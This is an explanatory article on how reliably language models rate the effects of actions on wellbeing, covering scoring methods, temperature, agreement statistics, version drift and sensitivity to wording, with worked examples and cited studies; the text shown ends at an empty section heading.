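# How reliable are language models when asked to rate the effects of actions on wellbeing?

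## What a wellbeing rating is and how its reliability is measured

A wellbeing rating is a number that a language model gives, when asked, for how much an action helps or harms someone. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Nobody designed these programs to measure welfare, but they will answer almost any question that asks for a number, within seconds and for very little money. Researchers have started to rely on the results. The ratings matter most to anyone drawn to utilitarianism, which *JETHICS* (2025) describes as the theory that an action is right "if and only if it maximizes overall well-being". A utilitarian has to know how much each option helps or harms each person, and that has always been hard to find out.

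### The rating and the sum it feeds

A complete prompt might read as follows (the pool and the people are fictional):

> Action: A city council closes a public swimming pool for a year of repairs.
>
> People affected: Amina is 71, swims there every morning and can't reach any other pool. Daniel is an unemployed builder, and the contractor hires him for the repairs.
>
> How much does the action change each person's wellbeing over that year, compared with leaving the pool open? Give one whole number per person from -10 (extreme harm) to +10 (extreme benefit), with 0 for no change. Give only the numbers.

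In direct scoring, a model rates the effects of one action at a time with numbers. For an action that affects two people, it might answer "Amina: -4. Daniel: +6." The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the model is given two actions or outcomes and judges which is better or worse.

Act utilitarianism turns such numbers into a decision by adding them up. For each action *a*, take every outcome *o* that might follow, multiply its probability by the change in wellbeing Δw that it brings to each person *i*, and sum over outcomes and people:

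$$V(a) = \sum_i \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,\Delta w_i(o)$$

The right action is the one with the largest V. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which formally treats moral theories as computations, likewise defines the theory by its adding up of effects across everyone affected. It also sums effects over time, with a discount factor that can give later effects less weight.

Suppose the contractor has a 50% chance of hiring Daniel. Closing the pool then scores -4 + (0.5 × 6) = -1. The council could instead patch the leaks and stay open, with a 10% chance that the patch fails and the pool shuts for the year, which scores 0.1 × -4 = -0.4. Patching scores 0.6 higher, and this difference between the total scores of the two best actions is the margin. If the model had rated the effect on Amina -3 instead of -4, a change of one point on a 21-point scale, closing would score 0 and patching -0.3, and the council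 would close the pool.

The closest published counterpart to this procedure concerns votes. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) the biography of a fictional American voter and a policy proposal. The models scored, from 0 to 100, how good it would be for that person if the proposal passed and if it failed. Some of the prompts defined the quantity as "overall well-being" and fixed 50 as neutral. In one version the model gave a short-term and a long-term score for each result, and a weighted sum picked the vote:

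$$U = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

For a voter in poor health and a proposed universal pension, GPT-4o gave scores of 85 and 90 if the proposal passed and 50 and 40 if it failed, so the vote is yes whatever the weight α. For another voter and universal healthcare, a Claude model gave 55 and 70 if the proposal passed and 75 and 50 if it failed, so the vote is yes when α is below one half and no when it is above. Because a language model wrote the voters' biographies, nobody can check the scores against a real person's interests, as Fulay and colleagues point out.

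### How a model produces the number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software then either draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). It adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats. A rating produced by sampling is therefore one draw from a spread of possible ratings.

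Suppose, for simplicity, that each score is one token and that for Amina's score the model assigns probability 0.2 to -5, 0.5 to -4 and 0.3 to -3. Temperature (T) controls how random the choice among them is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, so sampling gives -4 half the time. At T = 0.5 the share of -4 rises to about 66 percent, and as T approaches zero the model gives -4 every time, which amounts to greedy decoding. Temperature zero makes the answer repeatable but doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities. If two scores were split 51 to 49, the model would give the same one on every run, and a trivial edit to the prompt could switch it to the other.

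There is a way to use the whole spread. Multiply each possible score by its probability and add up:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s \cdot p(s)$$

For Amina this gives -3.9. If the probabilities were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, the mean would be -3.6, but greedy decoding would return -4 in both cases. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally describes this loss of information, which occurs because two distributions can have the same most probable score but different means.

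"LLM-as-a-judge" studies, in which one model grades text usually written by another, have tested this idea. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean consistently beat the most probable score, both when the judge graded one text at a time and when it compared several. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports only that probability-weighted scoring "usually" does better. Neither paper tested wellbeing ratings, but the calculation would be the same. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. Averaging many sampled answers gives approximately the same figure but takes more computation. The method also helps less when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the 2025 experiments, reasoning often concentrated the probability on one score, so the mean and the most probable score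 were nearly the same. Some of the uncertainty then lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to write.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

How much an action changes someone's wellbeing differs from how wrong the action is, how pleasant its description sounds, or how harmful a piece of text is. A nurse who gives the wrong drug through an honest mistake may badly harm the patient without doing much wrong. A root canal sounds dreadful but leaves the patient better off. Instructions for making a bomb are a harmful text, but they don't describe anyone suffering.

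Most of the available evidence concerns neighbouring questions, such as how wrong an act is. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) collected models' wrongness scores for acts that range from breaking a law to killing. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) has models rate scenarios from -2 ("most morally blameworthy") to +2 ("most morally praiseworthy"), so the scores measure moral judgement even though the scale resembles one for wellbeing. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presented models with short stories about harm, unfairness and impurity and asked separately about harm, bad consequences, wrongness and deserved punishment. Across model families, stories that scored higher for harm and bad consequences also scored higher for wrongness and deserved punishment. Wrongness ratings are therefore useful indirect evidence about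 wellbeing ratings, but not a substitute for them.

Pleasantness has the longest history. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of moral test items whose utilitarian part holds about 23,000 pairs of everyday scenarios. Crowdworkers ranked the scenarios by pleasantness, and the task was to train a model to give the more pleasant scenario in each pair a higher score. The paper argued against asking people for numbers because a coarse numeric scale would separate similar scenarios poorly, and because utility theory fixes neither a zero point nor a unit, so only the ordering was worth testing. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), written by trained philosophers, objected that only the hedonist version of utilitarianism equates wellbeing with pleasure, and that many of the labels were poor. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024),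 which used the same data, concedes that a single pleasantness score may miss long-term effects. A related body of work compares how models and people rate the emotional tone of words and pictures. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

Studies of harmful text usually collect ratings of requests that users might send to a chatbot. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests from 0 to 100, and they disagreed most about requests of intermediate to high harmfulness. Raters judge what a request might lead to if a chatbot complied, and the request often doesn't identify a particular victim.

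Models can also let one kind of value affect their ratings of another. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B, to rate sentences for morality and, separately, for grammar. Their morality ratings correlated with human morality ratings at 0.91 to 0.98 and did not depend on grammar. But their grammar ratings correlated at 0.37 to 0.43 with human ratings of the content's morality. Moral approval could affect wellbeing ratings in the same way.

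| Question put to the model | Typical evidence | Bearing on change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| How much does this action help or harm the person? | Scores for a policy's effect on one voter (Fulay and colleagues) | Direct |
| How wrong is the action? | Wrongness or blame scores for described acts | Fairly close when the act is wrong because it hurts someone; poor for intentions, duties and taboos |
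| How pleasant does it sound? | ETHICS pairs; emotional tone of words | Fairly close for brief everyday events; poor for delayed or mixed effects |
| How harmful is this text? | Harm scores for chatbot requests | Loose, though informative about how steadily models use a severity scale |

Few studies directly test how reliably models rate effects on wellbeing. Besides the voting study, *ManagerBench* (2025) comes close. It had models and people judge, on a 7-point scale, which of two actions was more harmful, and their average ratings were broadly similar. But averages can be similar even when models make large errors on single items, and the scale compares two actions without measuring the effect of either. Everything else in the table needs an argument to connect it to wellbeing.

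### Present uses, and the missing unit

Researchers already use similar ratings. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,801 image-text pairs that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, used GPT-4o to score the severity of the intended harm in each request. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic harm. GPT-4o scored only the baseline versions of each request, and the disguised versions were given the same scores, so any error in a baseline score carries over to them.

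*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to rate how safe chatbots' financial and medical advice was for the person who asked, on a scale from 1 to 7 based on the likelihood and severity of harm. For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from 5 to 3 when o3 also received a profile of the user. A good measure should show such a drop, since the same advice can seriously harm one person and not affect another. However, o3's scores were not formally validated against human ratings.

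Hedonic-Track GPT, a program on the Welfare Footprint Institute's *AI assisted tools* page, drafts estimates of how intense an animal's pain or pleasure is and how long it lasts, for example during piglet castration. The Institute warns that the outputs are drafts and not its own estimates, and tells anyone who combines several runs to report the median and the range. In content moderation, SafetyAnalyst adds up harms and benefits that a language model has listed.

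The animal tool has something close to a unit, which a bare scale from -10 to +10 lacks. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Technical Definitions* measure time spent at each named level of intensity, from "Annoying" to "Excruciating". The WELLBY, used in human policy, is a more tightly defined unit. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* defines it as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A scheme that raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for two years produces 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million at the British government's standard value of £13,000 each in 2019 prices. The definition fixes the quantity, the duration and the number of people, and the people themselves supply the scores. The "-4" for Amina has no comparable definition. The prompt names a period and labels the ends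 of the scale, but it doesn't specify whether her -4 and another person's -4 stand for the same loss, or whether -8 is twice as bad.

### Measuring agreement

Psychologists judge a measuring instrument by its reliability and validity. Ye and colleagues define reliability as the consistency of results across time, contexts and raters. Validity is whether the instrument measures what it is meant to measure. A model that answered -4 to every prompt would be perfectly consistent but would not measure wellbeing. Two forms of reliability matter most for wellbeing ratings. Repeat reliability is how closely a model's ratings agree when it is given the same prompt again. Invariance means that a rating stays the same when only something irrelevant to wellbeing changes, such as the order of the options.

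Ratings can contain both random and systematic error. Random error differs from run to run, and averaging independent runs divides its standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. For example, if single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, averages of 25 independent runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. Systematic error is a shift that recurs in every run under the same conditions, so averaging doesn't reduce it and rerunning the prompt doesn't reveal it.

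No single statistic is enough to measure how reliable a model's ratings are. For example, if people rate three actions 1, 3 and 5, and a model rates them 3, 5 and 7, the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly even though each of the model's ratings is two points higher.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Pearson's correlation, the ordinary version, measures how closely the relation follows a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the rank order. Both equal 1 here, even though all the model's scores are 2 too high. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap regardless of sign, is 2 and does show the problem.

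The shift matters to a utilitarian, who adds up benefits across people, but not to someone who only wants the three actions in order. For example, one action might give one person a benefit of 5, while another gives three people a benefit of 1 each. On the human ratings, the totals are 5 and 3, so the first action is better. On the model's ratings, they are 7 and 9, so the second is better, because the same error is added for each person.

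The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

One version of the intraclass correlation ignores constant shifts between raters and gives 1 for the example. Another counts them as error and gives 0.67, so readers need to know which version a study used. The result also depends on how much the true scores of the rated actions vary. If reruns add noise with a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.9 for a varied set of actions whose true scores have a variance of 9, but 0.5 for a set of similar actions whose true scores have a variance of 1.

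Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance. It divides the disagreement that the raters show (D_o) by the disagreement that would arise if the same ratings fell on the items at random (D_e), and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When disagreement is measured by squared gaps, the example has D_o = 4 and D_e = 8.8, so alpha is 0.55. The same six numbers therefore give 1, 0.67 or 0.55, depending on the statistic.

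Human raters show the same pattern. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated how harmful various prompts about disability were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Alpha for individual prompts was 0.63 on harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 on severity, which suggests how much agreement to expect from any rater on such questions.

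Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable a model appears. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with two experts' yes-or-no judgements of harm. Scores of 2 or more out of 5 counted as harmful. Raw agreement was 78 to 87 percent, but two raters who each label 85 percent of dialogues harmful at random will agree about 75 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, was only 0.33 to 0.39. *MHSafeEval* describes this as strong alignment, but the conventional label for kappas of that size, "fair", is more accurate.

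Correcting for chance can also make reliability look low when raters nearly agree. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of models' responses on five levels, and alpha was low for some models even though most disagreements were only one level wide. When nearly all ratings are at one end of a scale, little disagreement is expected by chance, so even small differences between raters can lower alpha substantially.

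The flip rate is the statistic closest to an actual decision. It is the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes after an irrelevant change to the prompt. If a model compares 100 pairs of actions, and 12 of its verdicts change when the two descriptions swap places, the flip rate is 12 percent. Close calls flip most easily, so the flip rate depends on how many close calls the test contains.

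## Variation when the same question is asked again

Suppose a council clerk sends the swimming-pool prompt to a model and gets -4 for Amina, then sends the identical prompt again and gets -3. The more often this happens, the lower the model's repeat reliability. Part of the variation comes from temperature, but some remains at temperature zero. Over months, the provider may also replace the model with a newer version, so the same prompt goes to a different model.

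The model studies below all concern judgments of text, such as essays and chatbot answers. They show how consistently models use a scale, but wellbeing ratings could be more or less consistent.

### Two very different results on one benchmark

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. A rater compares two chatbots' answers to a question and chooses A, B or a tie. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gave 761 of these comparisons to three open models, three times each with identical settings. Agreement across the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in 61 percent of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 17 models on the same benchmark, three to five times each. The models' alphas ranged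 from 0.89 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.94.

Both studies asked for A, B or a tie, so the answer format can't explain the gap. Progress in the models probably explains little of it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.27 in the 2025 study, and Llama 3.3 70B, the next release of the same size, scored 0.95 in the 2026 study. Qwen3 32B scored 0.56 in 2025, and the smaller Qwen3 8B scored 0.99 in 2026. If better models were simply more consistent, one would expect the larger model to score higher.

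Temperature differed a great deal. Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6, while Norman and colleagues used zero. Take a comparison on which a model gives A a probability of 60 percent and B 40 percent. At temperature 0.6 it chooses A about 66 percent of the time, so two runs agree in only 55 percent of cases. At temperature zero it chooses A every time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier retests in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature one. Qwen3's result fits that range: if all three runs agree in 61 percent of cases, two runs agree on average in at most 74 percent. (The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Rating Roulette* is one of the two papers they cite.)

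The studies also differed in how much the models reasoned. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in the 2025 study reason at length before they answer, and a different line of reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Norman and colleagues switched this reasoning off or limited it where they could. But Llama 3.1 has no reasoning mode and was still the least reliable model, so reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. The 2025 study also used only comparisons with at least two human ratings, about a third of the benchmark. Temperature probably explains most of the gap, but the exact share is unknown because neither study changed one of these conditions on MT-Bench while holding the rest fixed.

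Repeat reliability also depends on the question. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked the same three models whether summaries contradicted the articles they summarised, alpha rose to 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. When the models scored summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models were much more consistent on coherence than on fluency. In the 2026 study, mean alpha fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91, on a harder benchmark whose items have objectively correct answers, and GLM-5's alpha fell from 0.93 to 0.84. A model's reliability on MT-Bench therefore doesn't reliably indicate how it will do on wellbeing, which needs to be tested with wellbeing prompts. Such a test only works if the software doesn't return stored answers, because these would agree perfectly however reliable the model is.

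### What remains at temperature zero

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect of temperature directly. Twelve models scored student essays, including 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. Eleven of the models then scored 125 of the Brazilian essays again at temperature zero. Using temperature 0.7 accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variance between repeats, depending on the model.

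At temperature zero, one model gave the same score every time, while another kept 62 percent of its variance (79 percent of its standard deviation), the most of any model. Changing the temperature moved no model's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so in these data temperature added random error but almost no systematic error. The study is a single-author preprint. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores, but the only evidence of that timing is the author's own records.

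*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, also found variation at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers per task ten times each at this setting, with a fixed random seed, which is meant to make any random choices repeat. Repeated scores for the same answer still had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from -10 to +10, the same proportion would be about one point, and an error of one point was enough to reverse the decision about the pool.

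OpenAI, which runs GPT-4o mini, doesn't guarantee identical answers even under these settings. A common cause is rounding. Providers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes how the sums are rounded, which slightly alters the probabilities. When two scores are nearly tied, that can change which one the model gives. If the model writes an explanation first, one changed word near the start can alter the rest of the explanation and the score.

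Temperature zero might also make ratings less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that ratings from all three models matched human labels less often on the summary-checking task when sampling was switched off. This is weak evidence, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than one standard deviation of the results from single runs. They found a clearer benefit from repetition, as a majority vote over three sampled runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. A user who can run the model several times is therefore probably better off sampling and averaging, and keeping temperature zero for cases where someone else must be able to reproduce the number.

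### What averaging can and cannot remove

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging improves reliability. Psychologists use it to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. If a single run has reliability *r*, the average of *k* runs has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, measured as an intraclass correlation, random error and real differences between the actions contribute equal variance to the ratings. Averaging five runs divides the error variance by five and leaves the variance from real differences unchanged, so the reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.83.

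Each further run helps less, and ten runs would raise the figure only to 0.91. A model with a single-run reliability of 0.8 reaches 0.92 with three runs, while one that starts at 0.3 needs 21 runs to reach 0.9. The formula assumes that errors in different runs are independent. If a model gives the same number every time, as can happen at temperature zero, its repeat reliability is perfect and averaging changes nothing.

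Sunkavalli calculated, using another form of the same formula, that nine of the 12 models needed only one run to score essays with a reliability of 0.8, and the other three needed two. But the models' scores were often far from the human graders' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the Brazilian essays an average of 189 points lower than the human graders did.

Averaging can't remove an error of this kind. If a model's ratings are off by a constant *b* and have a random standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of *k* runs is

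$$E = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Across all the models in the essay study, the standard deviation between repeats was about 43 points. If Sonnet 4.6 varied by that much, this variation and the model's bias would together give a typical error of 194 points for one run and 189 for the average of 25. The improvement is small because, as Sunkavalli points out, repeating the question reduces random variation but not bias. The 25 runs would agree closely, so a user who looked only at their spread would think the score more accurate than it is.

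A constant shift is fairly easy to correct if some trustworthy human ratings exist. Sunkavalli estimated each model's shift from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the model's scores for other essays. The typical error, averaged over the models, fell from 191 to 160 points. Much of the remaining error came from disagreements with the human scores about particular essays, which recurred from run to run, although mistakes in the human scores must account for some of it. A model that rated wellbeing might both rate every effect two points too low and underrate loneliness in particular, and subtraction would fix only the first problem.

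A model can give consistent scores when asked again and still judge poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average scores of nine people. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent. But Llama's scores were 27.7 points away from the human averages, compared with 18.6 for Qwen. Llama mostly scored the answers too high, by 23 points on average.

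Llama's correlation with the human scores was also lower, at 0.275 compared with 0.340, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The difference in average error is much better supported. Tiwari doesn't report the temperature, and two models are too few to show that consistent models are generally worse.

Norman and colleagues found a similar case among their 17 models. Qwen3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, but it also had the highest flip rate, changing its verdict in 19 percent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Rerunning the original prompt would not have revealed this effect of answer order. It also would not show how much models differ from one another. In Dalerci and colleagues' tests, the variation between models was two to four times as large as the variation between GPT-4o mini's own runs.

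### When a new version replaces the model

Companies replace their models every few months, often under similar names. A new version can give systematically higher or lower scores than the old one, even though users may see it as the same rater with better judgment. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays and found a shift in every pair that was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

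| Older and newer model | Change in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | -133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | -19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 |

The direction of the shifts is unpredictable. Claude Sonnet gave higher scores after one release and much lower scores after the next. Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs, improving in two and worsening in two. Sunkavalli had expected that a new version might change the level of the scores but not how well they agreed with the human ones. All the models ran on one company's servers, so some of the shifts may come from changes in the software around a model rather than the model itself, and users can't easily tell these apart either.

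A drop of 133 points is 13 percent of the essay scale, equivalent to 2.7 points per person on a scale from -10 to +10. If the council rated closing the pool with one version of the model and patching it with the next, a shift that large could easily determine which option rates higher. There is no evidence that wellbeing ratings would shift by the same amount, but assuming they wouldn't shift at all would be unwise. The same version should rate every option in a decision, preferably within a short period.

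Sometimes the old version of a model is withdrawn before it can be compared with the new one. During the essay study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's, so it never scored the planned English essays. The best protection is a fixed set of test items. When the same 20 essays went to the old and new versions, a simple statistical test had at least an 86 percent chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. For wellbeing ratings, the equivalent would be a fixed list of described actions, with scores saved from the old version while it is still available.

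Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues collected all their results within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they warn that their figures describe only that period. An alpha of 0.94 for runs a few minutes or days apart does not show that the same prompt will produce the same rating next year.

### How consistently people answer

People's answers to questions about wellbeing also vary. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* follows the economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade in treating each answer as a true value plus a random error, so the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions estimates reliability. When the two occasions were an average of 27 days apart, the correlation was about 0.80 for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which combines several questions, and about 0.67 for single questions about life satisfaction.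 *How did the beginnings of the global COVID-19 pandemic affect mental well-being?* also reports 0.67 for another single question asked again after six weeks.

Feelings were less stable. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a retest correlation of 0.54 for a scale based on how often people had recently felt angry, worried, happy and sad. The retest sample was small, and people answered again after four to seven weeks.

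Alphas above 0.9 don't show that models judge wellbeing better than people do. Some of the change in people's answers is real, because moods and circumstances change within a month, while a model that rereads the same description a minute later has no real change to report. The two groups also answered different questions, since the people described their own lives and the models compared chatbot answers. A fair test would ask people to rate the effects of the same described actions twice, with enough time in between to forget their first answers. The text-grading benchmarks can't replace this test because, as Haldar and Hockenmaier point out, they don't record how consistently human raters repeat their own scores.

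The Satisfaction With Life Scale also shows how the Spearman-Brown formula can overestimate reliability. If each of the scale's five questions had a reliability of 0.67 and the errors were independent, the formula would predict 0.91 for the whole scale, well above the observed 0.80. One likely reason is that a bad day affects all five answers. Repeated runs of a model can share errors in the same way, for example when the model misinterprets the same ambiguous phrase in the prompt on every run.

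## Sensitivity to how the action and the question are worded

To find an error caused by a prompt's wording, an evaluator has to reword the prompt without changing the facts. Rerunning the same prompt can't reveal the error, because every run contains the same words. A wellbeing rating is invariant to wording if it stays the same when the action or the question is reworded and everyone's outcome is unchanged.

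### One outcome, two descriptions

Two descriptions of a hypothetical medical case both begin, "A hundred patients have an infection that will kill 40 of them without treatment. The hospital gives all of them a drug." One continues, "The drug saves 10 lives", and the other, "After treatment, 30 patients still die." In both, 10 people survive who would otherwise have died, so the drug has the same effect on wellbeing.

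Suppose a model rates the drug 25 times with each description, on a scale from -10 to +10, and the ratings average +7 when the description gives lives saved and +4 when it gives deaths remaining. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3. A difference of 3 is far too large to be chance, so the wording must have caused it. If an operation for the same patients scores +5, the wording determines whether the drug is rated above or below it.

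Tests of rewording need to be compared with repeated runs of the identical prompt. If 10 percent of a model's verdicts change after a rewording, but 10 percent also change when the same prompt is run again, the rewording may have had no effect.

A change in rating is harder to judge when the new wording also implies different facts. Without the shared opening, a reader can't tell from "30 patients still die" that the drug saved anyone, so a lower rating would be right. Even changing "Amina can't reach any other pool" to "Amina says she can't reach any other pool" introduces doubt about whether she can.

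Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent between a model's answers under a single ethical theory. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone, because the prompts also varied the moral tension slightly, and the study used three fairly small models with three prompts per scenario.

### Retelling everyday conflicts

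The most detailed test uses posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or gave no verdict. The models judged blame rather than scoring wellbeing, so the results bear on wellbeing only indirectly.

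Surface edits, which removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. Three identical runs on the unedited posts disagreed in 4 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits added little to this background variation.

But the two figures measure different things. A flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of three earlier ones, while a post counts towards self-disagreement if any of the three runs differs. A fourth run with the original wording would differ from the majority on only about a third to two thirds of the posts with self-disagreement. Averaged over the models, that is 3 to 6 percent of all posts, so surface edits probably had a small effect of their own. This effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which flipped on 7.3 percent of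 posts although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9 percent.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. These versions removed all references to Reddit and told the story either in the first person or in the third, with the poster as "the main person". They flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts overall, with 21.3 percent flipping in the first person and 27.3 percent in the third. In 37.9 percent of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped after a change of point of view.

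The new narration may not be the only cause of this. These versions also used different answer labels, such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of "YTA", the forum's abbreviation for "You're the Asshole". Some rewrites may also have changed more than intended. Two people checked 100 of them, and one saw unintended changes in 8 and the other in 19, though both thought the central conflict was intact in every one.

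A further set of edits added a sentence about how the narrator or other people saw the events, and flipped 10.8 percent of verdicts. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The switch may be reasonable, since a person's attitude can affect how much blame he deserves. A similar change in a rating of the girlfriend's wellbeing would be much harder to defend, because her experience is the same in both versions.

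| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Verdicts that everyone or no one was to blame were the most likely to flip after an edit, while verdicts that only the other party was to blame rarely changed. When a model's 15 repeated verdicts on the original prompt varied a good deal, an edit was also about twice as likely to flip the verdict as when they barely varied.

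### Changing the instructions

Some verdicts changed when the instructions changed but the story did not, as the last two columns of the table show. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8 percent of verdicts on average. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message in which developers set general rules for a model, changed 22.5 percent. These figures come from 100 unedited posts. In a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten texts, verdicts under different structured instructions agreed only 67.6 percent of the time.

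A model writes one token at a time, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. Otherwise, the explanation only has to fit the verdict already given. The models blamed one party alone slightly less often when they explained first (67.2 percent of judgments) than when they gave the verdict first (71.0 percent).

When the models were given no instructions, 55 percent of verdicts differed from the original ones. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. They were no longer being asked for a verdict, so much of this change isn't inconsistency. Some of it is also measurement error, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts and matched two human raters only 48 and 56 percent of the time.

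Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changing the instructions affected verdicts more than changing the story, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. The instruction tests used equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were the most stable, so the instruction tests contained a larger share of unstable cases. The ranking also depends on the model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict more often after a change in the story's point of view than after either change to the structured instructions.

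Longer reasoning helped little. Four models that reason at length before answering had an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent on the 1,200 texts, while the ordinary models had rates of 22 to 28 percent under different structured instructions. But the two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not explain even this small gap. QwQ-32B rechecked its conclusion in 63 percent of its written reasoning and was still the least stable of the four. When models rechecked a case under every set of instructions, their verdicts agreed across the instructions 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when they never rechecked. The most likely explanation is that hard cases cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

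### Moods and context

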